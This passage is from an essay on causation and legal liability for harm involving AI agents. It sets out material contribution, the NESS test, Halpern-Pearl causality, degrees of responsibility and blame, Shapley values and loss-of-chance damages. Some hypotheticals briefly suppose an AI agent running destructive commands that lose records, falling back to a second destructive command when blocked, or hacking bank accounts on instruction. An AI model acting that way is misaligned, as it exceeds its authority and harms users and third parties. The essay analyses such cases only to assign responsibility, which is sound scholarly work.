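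In Case B the evidence does allow an answer, because a chance of one in three is less than half. The family would probably lose for that reason, whatever the delay did to the patient's body. The patient in *Bailey* won partly because nobody could put a probability on what would have happened with proper care. Oddly, a hospital that keeps good statistics on its triage agent may therefore be better protected against such claims than one that keeps none.

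When *Holmes* came out, *Material Contribution and Holmes v Poeton Holdings Limited* (clinicalnegligence.blog, 2023) speculated that courts might later confine the rule, even though the case had given it a "new spark of energy". Both later decisions suggest that courts are doing so.

### The taskforce's two waste plants

By contrast, the final version of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on AI harms concludes that there is no reason in principle why courts could not apply the material contribution rule to harm caused by AI. The consultation draft did not discuss material contribution. The statement has no legal force, but Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of England's most senior judges, chairs the taskforce (Fountain Court Chambers, 2026).

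Lawyers summarise the rule's conditions differently. Mishcon de Reya describes several parties who each breach a duty and contribute to a single harm, where no contribution was "necessary or sufficient" by itself. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) describes a harm that "would have occurred in any event". Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, adds the condition that the damage would not have occurred without the wrongdoers' collective action. These descriptions are consistent if removing any one wrongdoer would not have prevented the harm but removing all of them would have, as in Case C.

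The taskforce's own example fits less well. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) report that it involves two waste plants, one with only human staff and one that uses an AI system. Both negligently discharge the same amount into a river, and together they take the pollution above a threshold.

If neither discharge would have passed the threshold alone, each is an ordinary but-for cause. Stopping either plant would have kept the river below the threshold, so a court needs no special rule. The example shows redundancy only if each discharge was enough alone, like the two fires that burn down a house. But then each contribution is sufficient, which doesn't match Mishcon de Reya's description. To match it, the example needs a third source. With only two equal plants, if the river would have passed the threshold without the first, the second plant's discharge was sufficient, and so was the first's,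 which was the same size.

Mishcon de Reya and Mills & Reeve both say that the Supreme Court has recently endorsed the rule as a general one, but neither names the decision. A likely candidate is *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), about insurance for businesses that closed during the pandemic. The court imagined 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No one person's push was necessary or sufficient, but the judges thought it appropriate to call each a cause. This is NESS reasoning, but the case was about the meaning of insurance policies, so it is only indirect authority on negligence.

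The taskforce's recommendation also conflicts with the decision about Jones's psychiatrist. In Case C, the answer to the but-for question is certain, because the fish would still have died without the agent's plant. Read literally, the Court of Appeal's rule would therefore exclude material contribution in the situation for which the taskforce recommends it. The court was considering doubtful evidence, not redundant polluters, so a later court could distinguish the decision. Until one does, the operator of the agent's plant can make this argument, which English law has not yet answered.

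The taskforce's version is also narrower than the older cases. As Mandagere summarises it, there must be several wrongdoers, whereas the other causes in *Bonnington* and *Bailey* were innocent. If the second and third plants had discharged their waste without negligence, the fish would still have died and the agent's plant would still pass the NESS test, but its operator might escape liability under the taskforce's version.

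Some of the statement's other suggestions deal with gaps in the evidence. Experts might fill a gap by running experiments on the AI system. If a developer should have recorded the system's inputs but did not, a court may judge the claimant's evidence generously and the developer's critically. These suggestions help a claimant show what an agent did, but they don't settle whether a redundant contribution counts.

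### What makes a set sufficient

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern praises the NESS test as simple and intuitive, but complains in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that it never makes clear what "sufficient" means. Suppose the river has an alarm that sounds only when the water contains at least two units of waste. Given that the alarm sounded, it follows that the fish died. If "sufficient" means only that the result follows, the alarm counts as a cause of the deaths, even though it only detects the waste.

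Wright replied in 2011 by distinguishing two kinds of sufficiency. The alarm is enough for someone to infer that the fish died, but a causally sufficient set has to satisfy the "if" part of a causal law. Such laws run in one direction, here from the waste to the deaths and from the waste to the alarm. No law runs from the alarm to the deaths, so the alarm doesn't count as a cause of them. This reply takes causal laws for granted, so it won't satisfy a philosopher who wants to explain causation in terms of something else. That matters less to a court, which can usually ask an expert, such as a biologist, what the relevant laws are.

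Wright's reply also deals with preemption. In an example of Wright's that Halpern retells, Victoria drinks tea that Paula has poisoned, but Sharon shoots her dead before the poison works. Paula's poisoning did not cause the death, even though the dose was large enough to kill, because poison kills by damaging a living body and Victoria died before it could. One of the conditions for death by poisoning was missing, so that set was never complete. Similarly, if the agent's plant opened its valve an hour after the fish died, its waste reached no living fish and belongs to no set sufficient for their deaths. An investigator has to know how a harm came about, and in what order, before applying the test.

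Beckers makes the definition exact with equations that state how each variable depends on the others. For Case C, let A, B and C be the number of units that each plant discharges, with A for the agent's plant:

the fish die if A + B + C ≥ 2

A set of facts is sufficient if the equation gives the result whatever values the remaining variables take. A = 1 and B = 1 are together sufficient, because the fish die whether C is 0 or 1, but B = 1 alone is not. This answers Halpern's complaint that a definition was missing. Halpern had also offered a formal version, but Beckers objects that it gives the wrong answer when a trainee assassin loses his nerve and his supervisor shoots instead. It does not count the supervisor's shot as a cause, even though the victim would have lived without it.

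The exact version has a fault of its own, because it also counts causes of causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy can each throw a rock at the same bottle, and if both throw, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If Suzy doesn't throw, Billy's rock breaks the bottle instead. Her not throwing allowed Billy's rock to hit the bottle, and that hit caused the breakage, so the exact version counts her not throwing as a cause of the breakage, a result Beckers calls unacceptable.

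The repair, which Beckers calls the counterfactual NESS definition, adds a comparison of routes. A route is the list of variables through which an act produces a result. An act is a cause if it produces the result along some route and an alternative to the act would not have produced the same result along that route or any part of it. Suzy's restraint produces the broken bottle through two variables, whether her rock hits and whether Billy's does. Had she thrown, she would have broken the bottle through the first variable alone, which is part of the same route, so her restraint is no longer a cause. When both throw, her throw breaks the bottle through that first variable only. Had she not thrown, the bottle would have broken along a route that also includes whether Billy's rock hits, so her throw still counts as a cause.

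The agent's plant in Case C also passes this stricter test, because its discharge helped to kill the fish and keeping its valve shut would not have helped to kill them. Beckers presents the definition as a compromise between the NESS test and theories based on difference-making. But the definition requires only a difference in what the act does, so a defender of the but-for test can reply that people who fish in the river lost nothing because of the discharge.

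Whoever writes the equations also decides how finely to divide the causes. Their choice to treat a two-unit discharge as one variable or two determines whether a smaller polluter is a cause. Halpern observes that disagreements about causes are often disagreements about the model.

AI agents raise a further difficulty because they may respond differently to the same instruction. Whittaker reports that the taskforce treats an unpredictable relationship between input and output as part of what makes a system AI. If a careless instruction leads an agent to open the valve only one time in ten, the instruction and the circumstances don't seem sufficient for the discharge, and the person who gave the instruction seems to have caused nothing. A defender of the test can add the missing conditions to the set, including the random numbers the software drew on that occasion. The instruction then becomes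 a necessary part of a sufficient set, but proving this would require a complete record of the run.

### Three plants or three hundred

Even when sufficiency is well defined, the test counts many things as causes. Suppose that 300 plants discharge one unit each and that two units are still enough to kill the fish. Every plant belongs to 299 sufficient pairs, so every plant counts as a cause of the deaths, as in Case C. Wright responds to such worries that causation is only one element of liability. A claimant must still prove that each operator was careless, and courts can refuse to hold people liable for trivial contributions.

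That answer works for the farm, whose leak is tiny beside the plants' discharges, but not as well for 300 equal plants. If a court excuses one operator because one unit in 300 is trivial, it must excuse them all, and nobody is liable for the dead fish. If it excuses none, English law as stated in *Holmes* could make each operator liable for the entire loss, as if there had been only three.

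## The view that responsibility comes in degrees

The NESS test counts each plant as a cause of the fish's deaths whether three plants pollute the river or 300. But each plant comes closer to being decisive when there are only three. With three plants, as in Case C, the agent's discharge would have determined whether the fish died if one of the other plants had stayed closed. With 300, 298 of the other 299 would have had to stay closed.

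Two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this difference into a number. They define an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. In Case C, k is 1, so each plant's degree is 1/2. With 300 plants, each plant's degree is 1/299. An act that was not a cause has a degree of 0.

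Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five people would have to switch sides before any remaining vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, each of the six people who voted for the winner has a degree of 1, and the other five have a degree of 0. The degree measures how close an act was to being decisive. It isn't a share of the outcome, since six people can each have a degree of 1 for the same victory.

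### Case C in equations

Counting changes requires a model of what would have happened if things had been different. Chockler and Halpern use a structural causal model, which is a set of variables and equations like those that Beckers used for the NESS test. For Case C, the equations are:

A = u₁, B = u₂, C = u₃

D = 1 if A + B + C ≥ 2, and D = 0 otherwise

As before, A, B and C are the units of waste that each plant discharges, with A for the agent's plant. D = 1 means the fish die. The values u₁, u₂ and u₃ come from outside the model and stand for whatever determined whether each plant opened its valve. On the day in question, all three are 1.

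The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, so the right-hand side determines the left but never the reverse. If a poacher had killed the fish with dynamite, D would be 1, but that would not have opened any valve. To see what would have happened without the agent's discharge, an investigator replaces A = u₁ with A = 0, leaves the other equations alone, and recalculates D. It is still 1, because the other two plants discharge two units.

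Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, used such models to define an "actual cause". The definition revises two earlier ones that Halpern had developed with Judea Pearl. A set of events is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The events and the outcome all happened.
- Changing the events would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other facts held at their actual values.
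- The set contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the other conditions.

The agent's discharge and the deaths both happened. But closing the agent's valve would not have saved the fish, even with the other plants held at their actual values, because those plants did discharge waste. The agent's discharge is therefore not a cause by itself. The causes are the three pairs of plants, which are also the smallest groups that a defender of the but-for test could hold responsible. Closing both plants in a pair would have saved the fish and closing only one would not, so both are needed. The set of all three plants fails the last condition because it includes a plant that isn't needed.

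Halpern calls each member of such a pair "part of a cause" and observes that what people ordinarily call causes are often only parts of causes in this sense. Case C differs in this respect from a river with only two plants, where each discharge would be a cause by itself.

Chockler and Halpern used the earliest definition, which also lets an investigator change other facts. If the investigator imagines the second plant closed, the agent's plant becomes decisive, so the agent's discharge is a full cause. To fit the newer definition, Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, divide 1 by the number of events in the cause plus the number of facts held fixed, choosing the cause that makes this total smallest. In Case C, the cause has two members and the investigator holds nothing fixed, so the degree is again 1/2. Halpern showed in 2008 that, under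 certain conditions, the Halpern-Pearl approach and a version of the NESS test identify the same causes.

Holding facts fixed matters in cases of preemption. When Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's would have, the investigator can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit it. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would then have survived, so her throw is a cause. Holding actual facts fixed never makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw. Similarly, if the agent's plant opened its valve an hour after the fish were dead, its discharge is not part of any cause and has a degree of responsibility of 0. To distinguish this case from Case C, the model must include a variable for whether the late waste reached living fish.

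Halpern also considers a case in which one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a but-for cause and has a degree of responsibility of 1. If 50 kilograms are enough, only the two companies together are a cause, and each has a degree of 1/2. If it takes 80, the first company is the only cause and the second has a degree of 0.

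The earlier definitions could count the smaller company as a cause in that last case too, but only if the larger one could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms. Halpern wondered why the smaller company's status as a cause should depend on what the larger one was able to do, and said it wasn't clear what the right answer was. The same doubt applies to the river where one plant discharged two units and the agent's plant discharged one, and where the 2015 definition doesn't count the agent's plant as a cause at all.

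### What the hospital should have known

In Case B, the delay's degree of responsibility is 1 if prompt treatment would have saved the patient and 0 if the illness was already untreatable, but nobody knows which was true. For such situations, Chockler and Halpern define a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the average of the possible degrees of responsibility, weighted by their probability.

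Chockler and Halpern explain the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad. Ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle contains a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The marksman who fired the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

In Case B, the delay determines whether the patient survives in 15 of every 100 cases, so the expected degree of responsibility is 0.15 before anyone knows the patient's outcome. Once the patient has died, it rises to one third, which is also the probability that the delay caused the death.

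The formal definition of blame uses what a person believed before acting. Chockler and Halpern also discuss using what the person believed afterwards or should have believed. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and a patient with high blood pressure dies from it. Based on what the doctor believed beforehand, the degree of blame is 0. But the danger was well documented, and a doctor who had read about it and checked the patient's blood pressure would have expected the death.

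The hospital in Case B is in a similar position if it never tested its triage agent and assumed that the agent made no serious mistakes. Its blame is close to 0 if it is judged by that assumption. A lawyer for the family would argue that it should be judged by the beliefs it would have had after proper testing. Chockler and Halpern point out that different legal theories have relied on each of the three sets of beliefs. Someone has to choose a set before calculating blame, and in a negligence case much of the dispute is about that choice.

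Halpern suggests that blame could also handle the case of the smaller of two polluters. Suppose the operator of the agent's plant thought the larger plant was equally likely to discharge one unit or two. If the larger plant discharged one, the agent's unit would be decisive, and its degree of responsibility would be 1. If the larger plant discharged two, that degree would be 0. The operator's blame is the average of the two, 1/2, even if the larger plant in fact discharged two.

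This measure of blame is narrower than what people usually mean by the word, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives that were available. In their example, President Truman was clearly partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but a moral judgment of his decision would also have to consider what else he could have done.

### Shares that add up to the whole

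In Case C, the three degrees of responsibility add up to 3/2. Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture, always add up to the whole. Calculating them for Case C means imagining that the plants open their valves one at a time, and assigning the deaths to whichever plant takes the river to two units. The plants can open in six orders. The second plant to open always kills the fish, and each plant is second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 2/6, or 1/3.

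| Situation | Degree of responsibility of each | Sum of the degrees | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plants, both needed | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Case C | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/3 |
| 300 plants, two needed | 1/299 | 300/299 | 1/300 |
| Winner's voters, 6–5 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| Winner's voters, 11–0 | 1/6 | 11/6 | 1/11 |

A regulator who wants to know whether fixing one plant would have prevented the harm can use the degree of responsibility, which is 1 only if it would have. The Shapley value doesn't show this, because it is 1/2 for each of two plants that were both needed to cause the harm and also for each of two fires that were each enough alone. But someone who has a fixed loss to divide needs the Shapley value or something like it.

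*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the Shapley approach to groups of agents whose actions have uncertain results. The properties it establishes include consistency, which means that an agent's share of responsibility never falls when the agent's influence grows.

### Agents that would have tried again

When an agent can act more than once, having a backup plan can lower its degree of responsibility. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives the example of an assassin who has two opportunities to poison a victim's water and takes the first. If the assassin had no plan to use the second, the poisoning has a degree of 1. If the assassin would have used the second after missing the first, the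 first poisoning is decisive only when the investigator holds fixed the fact that there was no second poisoning. Holding this extra fact fixed lowers the degree to 1/2, so the more determined assassin appears less responsible.

This matters for AI agents because they routinely try something else when a step fails. Suppose the repair agent in Case A would have run a second destructive command if something had blocked the first. By the same calculation, its degree of responsibility for the 50 lost records would be 1/2, compared with 1 for an agent with no fallback, so a developer could lower an agent's degree of responsibility by making it more persistent.

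Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore require that an agent be unable to reduce its own degree of responsibility by increasing the number of its actions that would have to change. Their method meets this condition by not counting an agent's own fallback actions. Both assassins then have a degree of responsibility of 1.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also object to how the 2015 definition treats agents that react to each other. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine instead. The bodyguard could not have prevented the death, because the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote. Under the 2015 definition, the bodyguard's choice still counts as a cause, because if the investigator holds the assassin's choice of wine fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. In their version, an action can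 be part of a cause only if the agent would still have had the same information in the imagined alternative. They also extend the ban on superfluous events to the facts that the investigator holds fixed, which clears the bodyguard.

To see how much such faults matter, they simulated a card game in which two agents play as a team against two opponents. For each of five hand sizes, they took 50 games that the agents failed to win and worked out which of the agents' moves had caused the result. In half of the games with six-card hands, the 2015 definition wrongly treated at least two of the agents' 12 moves as parts of causes. The largest total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility from correcting the faults in any game was between 50% and 112%, depending on the scoring method, but a typical change may have been much smaller. With the Chockler-Halpern formula, removing superfluous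 facts changed the degrees in only one of the 250 games.

In the simulated game, the investigators also knew every agent's strategy and every random event. They would rarely know this much after a real incident.

### Choosing the variables

Two people who agree about every fact can still calculate different degrees of responsibility if they choose different variables. In Case C, an investigator could add a variable for each way the fish might have died: one for each pair of plants acting without the third, and one for all three acting together. Because all three did act together, the investigator can hold fixed the fact that the other two plants did not kill the fish without the agent's plant. Given that fact, closing the agent's valve would have saved the fish, so the agent's discharge becomes a cause by itself. The original formula counts only facts that have to change, so the discharge's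 degree rises from 1/2 to 1. The formula that Alechina and colleagues use also counts facts held fixed, so the degree stays at 1/2.

Halpern considers it reasonable that extra variables can turn part of a cause into a cause, since people would add them only if they cared how the outcome came about. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, goes further and calls the dependence on a model "a feature of the definition", because it makes people argue about which model best represents the world, as lawyers already do. That is a good defence when evidence can settle the argument. For example, the side from which a bullet entered the body can show who fired it. But the two models of Case C describe the same river equally accurately, so no evidence could favour one over the other.

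Sometimes even a complete set of equations isn't enough to identify the causes of an outcome. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, but an assassin has already decided against using the poison. The victim survives if the assassin holds back, the bodyguard acts, or both. Equations of the same form describe a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match could have started. Most people would call the lightning a cause of the fire, but would not call the antidote a cause of the victim's survival.

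Halpern's solution is to rank possible situations by how normal they are, and to ignore those that are less normal than what actually happened or that can't be compared with it. This gives the intuitive answer about the antidote, but Halpern acknowledged that it also gives the modeller more freedom. A modeller can prevent any event from counting as a cause by ranking the actual situation as more normal than the relevant alternatives. Legal standards partly limit this freedom, since breaking a safety rule counts as less normal than following it.

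### Comparing the numbers with people's judgments

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the Chockler-Halpern measure matches the way people allocate responsibility "at a qualitative level". Halpern's 2014 review describes more mixed evidence. One experiment suggested that people do something like counting the changes needed to make an act decisive. A later one found that they also consider how many ways there are to make it decisive.

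People also seem to care whether the agent is a human or an AI. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes cases in which one party tells another to hack bank accounts for money, and the other does so. When one was a human and the other an AI system, participants judged the human to be more of a cause and more blameworthy, whichever of them gave the instruction. If the hacking required both the instruction and the execution, the formula gives each party a degree of 1, so it can't reproduce this difference.

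A defender of Chockler and Halpern's measure can reply that it doesn't have to reproduce the difference in how people judge humans and AI systems. People may think that a human understood the wrong and an AI system didn't, which is a judgment about intention, and Chockler and Halpern left intention out on purpose. The results are a better reason to keep the measure separate from an overall verdict than to reject it.

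### The number of sets to check

Computing a degree of responsibility can require searching every set of events that might be a cause. With 12 yes-or-no actions there are 4,096 sets, and with 100 there are more than 10³⁰. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. Computing the degree is generally harder.

Alechina and colleagues showed that the problem is easier for many team plans, such as a road project in which workers must lay cables before others surface the road. If completing a task can only help the plan, a computer can find the causes of a failure quickly, though finding degrees of responsibility remains NP-complete. If there is also only one way to prepare for each task, a computer can do both quickly. AI agents don't always work this way, since one step can undo another, as the failed repair did in Case A.

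The Shapley value has the same difficulty, because the number of combinations doubles with each additional participant. Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi, in *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, propose an approximation that considers only small sets of faulty components. They compared it with the Shapley value on 1,000 randomly generated systems of each size from 5 to 14 components. With sets of up to three components, the two methods usually agreed exactly. They differed substantially in at most about 7% of the systems of any one size.

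### From a degree to a payment

Suppose the dead fish in Case C were worth £90,000. If each operator paid its degree of responsibility times the loss, each would pay £45,000, and the people who fish the river would receive £135,000. If only two plants had polluted the river, those people would receive £180,000 for the same fish.

Dividing each degree by the sum of the degrees makes them add up to 1, and in Case C it gives each operator one third, as the Shapley value does. But it does not correct for the size of a contribution. Halpern imagines two voters who both support the winner, one controlling 1,000 votes that can be split and the other controlling one vote. The smaller voter still has a degree of 1/2, because a single change to how the larger voter splits the block would make the smaller one decisive. Halpern calls the measure "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests alternatives,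 such as giving more weight to larger voters, but does not settle on one.

The amount of harm needs its own measure. For example, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) measures harm partly by how far an outcome falls below a default.

Aryan and colleagues design their method for a manufacturer that has compensated the victims of an accident and wants to recover the money from its suppliers, under a formula written into their contracts. The method compares each component with its specification and calculates how much closer to safety the system would be if that component had worked properly. In one example, an emergency braking system brakes too hard, and repairing any two of three faulty components would prevent the failure. Case C has the same structure. Two of the components have equally large errors and each receive about 35% of the liability, while the third, which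 has a smaller error, receives about 30%. A fourth faulty component receives none because repairing it would not help prevent the failure.

A contract can specify in advance what each component should do and which components count, but strangers who pollute the same river have no such agreement. Under the method of Aryan and colleagues, every component's liability is zero if outside conditions were enough to cause the failure by themselves. The other two plants discharged enough to kill the fish without the agent's plant, so the operator of the agent's plant would want a court to treat them as outside conditions. That would reduce the operator's share from one third to zero.

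## The view that damages should follow probability

In Case B, there is a one-in-three chance that the delay caused the patient's death. The hospital therefore pays nothing under the but-for test, but on the fourth view it should pay one third of the damages.

Courts already use probabilities when they value a loss. If a careless driver kills a pedestrian who had a 30% chance of dying from cancer, the court reduces the damages to allow for that risk. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), an English court compensated a woman for a missed chance in a beauty contest after the organiser failed to tell her in time that she was a semi-finalist. The dispute is over whether damages should also reflect the probability that the defendant caused the injury.

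### Two patients with cancer

*Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983) concerned a man whose doctors negligently failed to diagnose his lung cancer. Expert evidence put his chance of surviving five years at 39% with a prompt diagnosis and 25% after the delay. He died, and under the ordinary rule his family would have recovered nothing, because he would probably have died even with a prompt diagnosis. The Washington Supreme Court allowed the claim. The judge who wrote the lead opinion warned that the ordinary rule would give doctors a "blanket release from liability" whenever a patient's chance of survival was below 50%.

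According to Simons (2023), *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome*, a concurring opinion in the case had more influence on later courts. It treated the lost chance of survival as the injury, rather than the death. The family could easily prove that the delay had probably reduced that chance, so the standard of proof did not have to change. Under this doctrine, called loss of chance, the damages would be 14% of the full amount, because the chance of survival had fallen from 39% to 25%.

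In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts adopted the doctrine in a case about undiagnosed stomach cancer. The court's method has five steps:

1. Work out the full damages for the death.
2. Find the patient's chance of survival just before the negligence.
3. Find the chance that remained after it.
4. Subtract the second chance from the first.
5. Multiply the full damages by the difference.

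The jury found that the patient's chance had been 37.5% and that the doctor had destroyed all or nearly all of it. It put the full damages at $875,000, so the award for the lost chance was $328,125. The reduction applies only to harm whose cause is uncertain. If the negligence also caused separate pain, the doctor pays for that in full.

A 2015 survey cited in Pressman's *Probabilistic Tort Law* (2026) found that 24 American states had adopted some version of the loss-of-chance doctrine, 17 had rejected it, and the rest had not decided. In England, the House of Lords refused in both *Hotson* and *Gregg* to award damages for a lost chance of recovery.

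### Fifteen per cent or one third

Simons discusses an example with the same numbers as Case B. The *Matsuyama* method gives the family 15% of full damages, because the delay raised the risk of death from 30% to 45%. But the probability that the delay caused this death is 15/45, or 33%. If F is the full amount, B the risk of death with proper care and C the risk after the negligence, the two methods are:

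subtraction: damages = (C − B) × F

ratio: damages = (C − B) / C × F

Under the ratio approach, the court multiplies the damages by the attributable fraction. Simons argues for this approach because the court already knows that the patient died, so the 15% figure is out of date, since it also covers the 55 in every 100 patients who survived.

Across 100 patients, the delay kills 15. If each death is valued at $1 million, the hospital has caused $15 million of harm.

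| Rule | Each of the 45 families receives | Each of the 55 survivors receives | Hospital pays in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% threshold | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Subtraction | $150,000 | $0 | $6.75 million |
| Subtraction, if survivors can also claim | $150,000 | $150,000 | $15 million |
| Ratio | $333,333 | $0 | $15 million |
| Full damages for any added risk | $1 million | $0 | $45 million |

Under subtraction, the hospital pays for all the harm it caused only if the survivors can claim too, but the delay did them no lasting harm.

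Subtraction also gives odd results when the risks are low. If negligence raises the risk of death from 10% to 35%, the family receives 25% of full damages, the same as for a rise from 50% to 75%. Yet in the first case there is a 71% probability (25/35) that the negligence caused the death, so the family should recover full damages under the ordinary rule.

Simons thinks that courts adopted subtraction largely by accident. The law professor Joseph King, whose 1981 article inspired the *Herskovits* concurrence, used the example of a doctor who eliminates a patient's 40% chance of survival. C is then 100%, so both methods give 40%. The methods differ only when some chance remains, and Simons found no case where a court explicitly compared them. In *Herskovits* the difference was small, 14% against 19%. The American Law Institute's drafters have since considered both methods and kept subtraction,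 because it fits the way most courts define the injury.

### Whether a lost chance is an injury

Simons objects mainly to that definition. If losing a chance of avoiding harm is an injury, then a speeding driver injures everyone on the pavement, and all of them could sue even if the car hit nobody. Courts don't allow such suits. Most courts that award damages for a lost chance refuse them to a patient who hasn't yet suffered the harm, which is hard to explain if the lost chance is itself the injury.

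Defenders can reply that a chance of survival is valuable, since patients would pay more for a careful doctor even if their prospects were poor. Simons accepts this as a reason to award some damages. But losing a chance of avoiding pain isn't itself painful, and a patient who recovers fully has nothing to be compensated for except perhaps the worry.

Simons would still treat the death as the injury and make an explicit exception to the standard of proof. Courts have made such exceptions before. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards the claimant, who could not prove which of them had hit him. The California Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that he had not fired the shot that hit the claimant, and it did so without redefining the injury as a lost chance of not being shot.

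On this approach, a claimant must have suffered the harm, not just been exposed to a risk of it. This requirement also addresses part of Baroness Hale's worry in *Gregg* about redescribed injuries, though courts would still have to decide which cases qualify for the exception. Simons limits the exception to medical negligence that regularly leaves patients unable to meet the 50% threshold and for which reliable statistics exist.

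Simons does accept subtraction for a living patient who may or may not die, if a court allows such a claim at all. In a Louisiana case, a late diagnosis had raised a patient's risk of death from 25% to 58%, and the court upheld an award based on the 33-point difference. If she had died before the trial, the probability that the delay caused her death would have been 33/58, or 57%, and her family could have claimed full damages.

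### Several possible wrongdoers

In Case B, the other possible cause, besides the hospital's negligence, is an illness, so there is no one else to sue. Courts have gone further when the other possible causes were also wrongful acts.

*Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) concerned workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, after several employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not determine whose asbestos had caused the disease, so every employer would have escaped liability under the but-for test. The House of Lords held that it was enough for liability that each employer had materially increased the risk.

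In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords decided that each employer should pay only in proportion to its share of the risk. If three employers had exposed a worker equally to asbestos and two had gone bankrupt, the worker would recover only one third of the damages. Parliament reversed this result within three months. Under section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, any responsible employer must pay a mesothelioma victim in full, and can then seek contributions from the others.

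The Act covers only mesothelioma. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), the Court of Appeal applied the proportional rule from *Barker* to lung cancer. The exception remains narrow, however, as *Rehman* shows.

Parliament's objection to *Barker* has less force in Case B. Under proportional liability, a mesothelioma victim can't recover the shares owed by bankrupt employers, even though somebody's negligence probably caused the whole disease. In Case B, the family doesn't recover two thirds of the damages because there is a two-thirds chance that the illness alone killed the patient.

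In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court divided damages by market share. Doctors had prescribed the drug DES to prevent miscarriage, and it caused cancer in some of the daughters of women who took it. Many companies had made DES to the same formula, and by the time the daughters fell ill, few could find out which company had supplied their mothers. The court allowed a daughter to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. A company with 10% of sales would pay 10% of her damages unless it could prove that it had not made the drug her mother took.

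In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) proposes market-share liability for cases where a victim can't find out which company's AI system caused the harm. Lior argues that the rule suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models are built in similar ways, and some harms may appear only years later, as with the drug DES. The rule would also give companies a reason to keep track of the products they release. Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to apply it beyond DES, partly because they require the products to be interchangeable.

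That requirement is a serious obstacle because AI systems can differ greatly in how often they fail. A DES company's sales were a fair measure of the harm it did, since the drug was equally dangerous whoever made it. But suppose one AI company handles 80% of consultations and makes one fatal error per million, while another handles 20% and makes six per million. The smaller company causes 60% of the deaths but would pay only 20% of the damages. Market share also replaces only proof of who made the product. A daughter in a DES case still has to prove that the drug made her ill, and the family in Case B, who already know whose agent was involved, don't know whether the delay made a difference.

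### The same small risk, two million times

Proportional damages matter most when one defendant repeats the same small error many times. Suppose that people consult a medical AI agent 2 million times, and its developer carelessly failed to fix a fault that raises the risk of death from 1.0 to 1.2 in 10,000. The fault increases the number of deaths among these people from 200 to 240.

The attributable fraction is 40/240, or one sixth. If the statistics are the only evidence, no family can meet a 50% threshold, so the developer pays nothing for 40 deaths. Under the ratio method, each of the 240 families receives a sixth of full damages, which adds up to 40 full awards.

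At such low risks, the ratio and subtraction methods produce very different damages. The fault adds 0.002 percentage points to each person's risk, so under subtraction the damages for a $1 million death would be $20. The 240 families would receive $4,800 in total, compared with $40 million under the ratio method. If repairing the fault cost $10 million, the developer would have a financial reason to repair it only under the ratio method.

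Pressman concedes that an all-or-nothing rule need not weaken deterrence in general. A defendant whose cases vary will pay too much in some and too little in others. In an example from Simons, a boat owner who carries no life jackets can't know in advance whether a passenger who falls overboard will drown at once or stay afloat long enough for a life jacket to help. The owner might have to pay damages, and so has a reason to buy life jackets. Pressman argues that the exception is a defendant who can expect to stay on one side of the threshold. The developer is such a defendant, because the relative risk is 1.2 however many people use the agent.

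Evidence about individual patients would change who gets paid. For example, the transcripts might show that the agent told 30 people with obvious symptoms of a heart attack to wait, and that prompt care would have saved them. Their families could then recover in full under the ordinary rule. The fault would have caused 10 of the other 210 deaths, so under proportional liability each of those families would receive 1/21 of full damages. The developer would still pay the equivalent of full damages for 40 deaths.

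Simons notes that doctors have professional and personal reasons, besides liability, to treat patients well. A developer may care about its reputation, but users are unlikely to notice 40 extra deaths spread over 2 million consultations.

### Paying families whom the defendant did not harm

Proportional damages would give every family in that example the wrong amount. Of the 240 families, 200 would receive money for deaths that the agent did not cause, and the other 40 would receive far too little. The ordinary rule gives the right result in most cases. Maryland's highest court rejected loss of chance in *Fennell v. Southern Maryland Hospital Center* (1990) partly for this reason.

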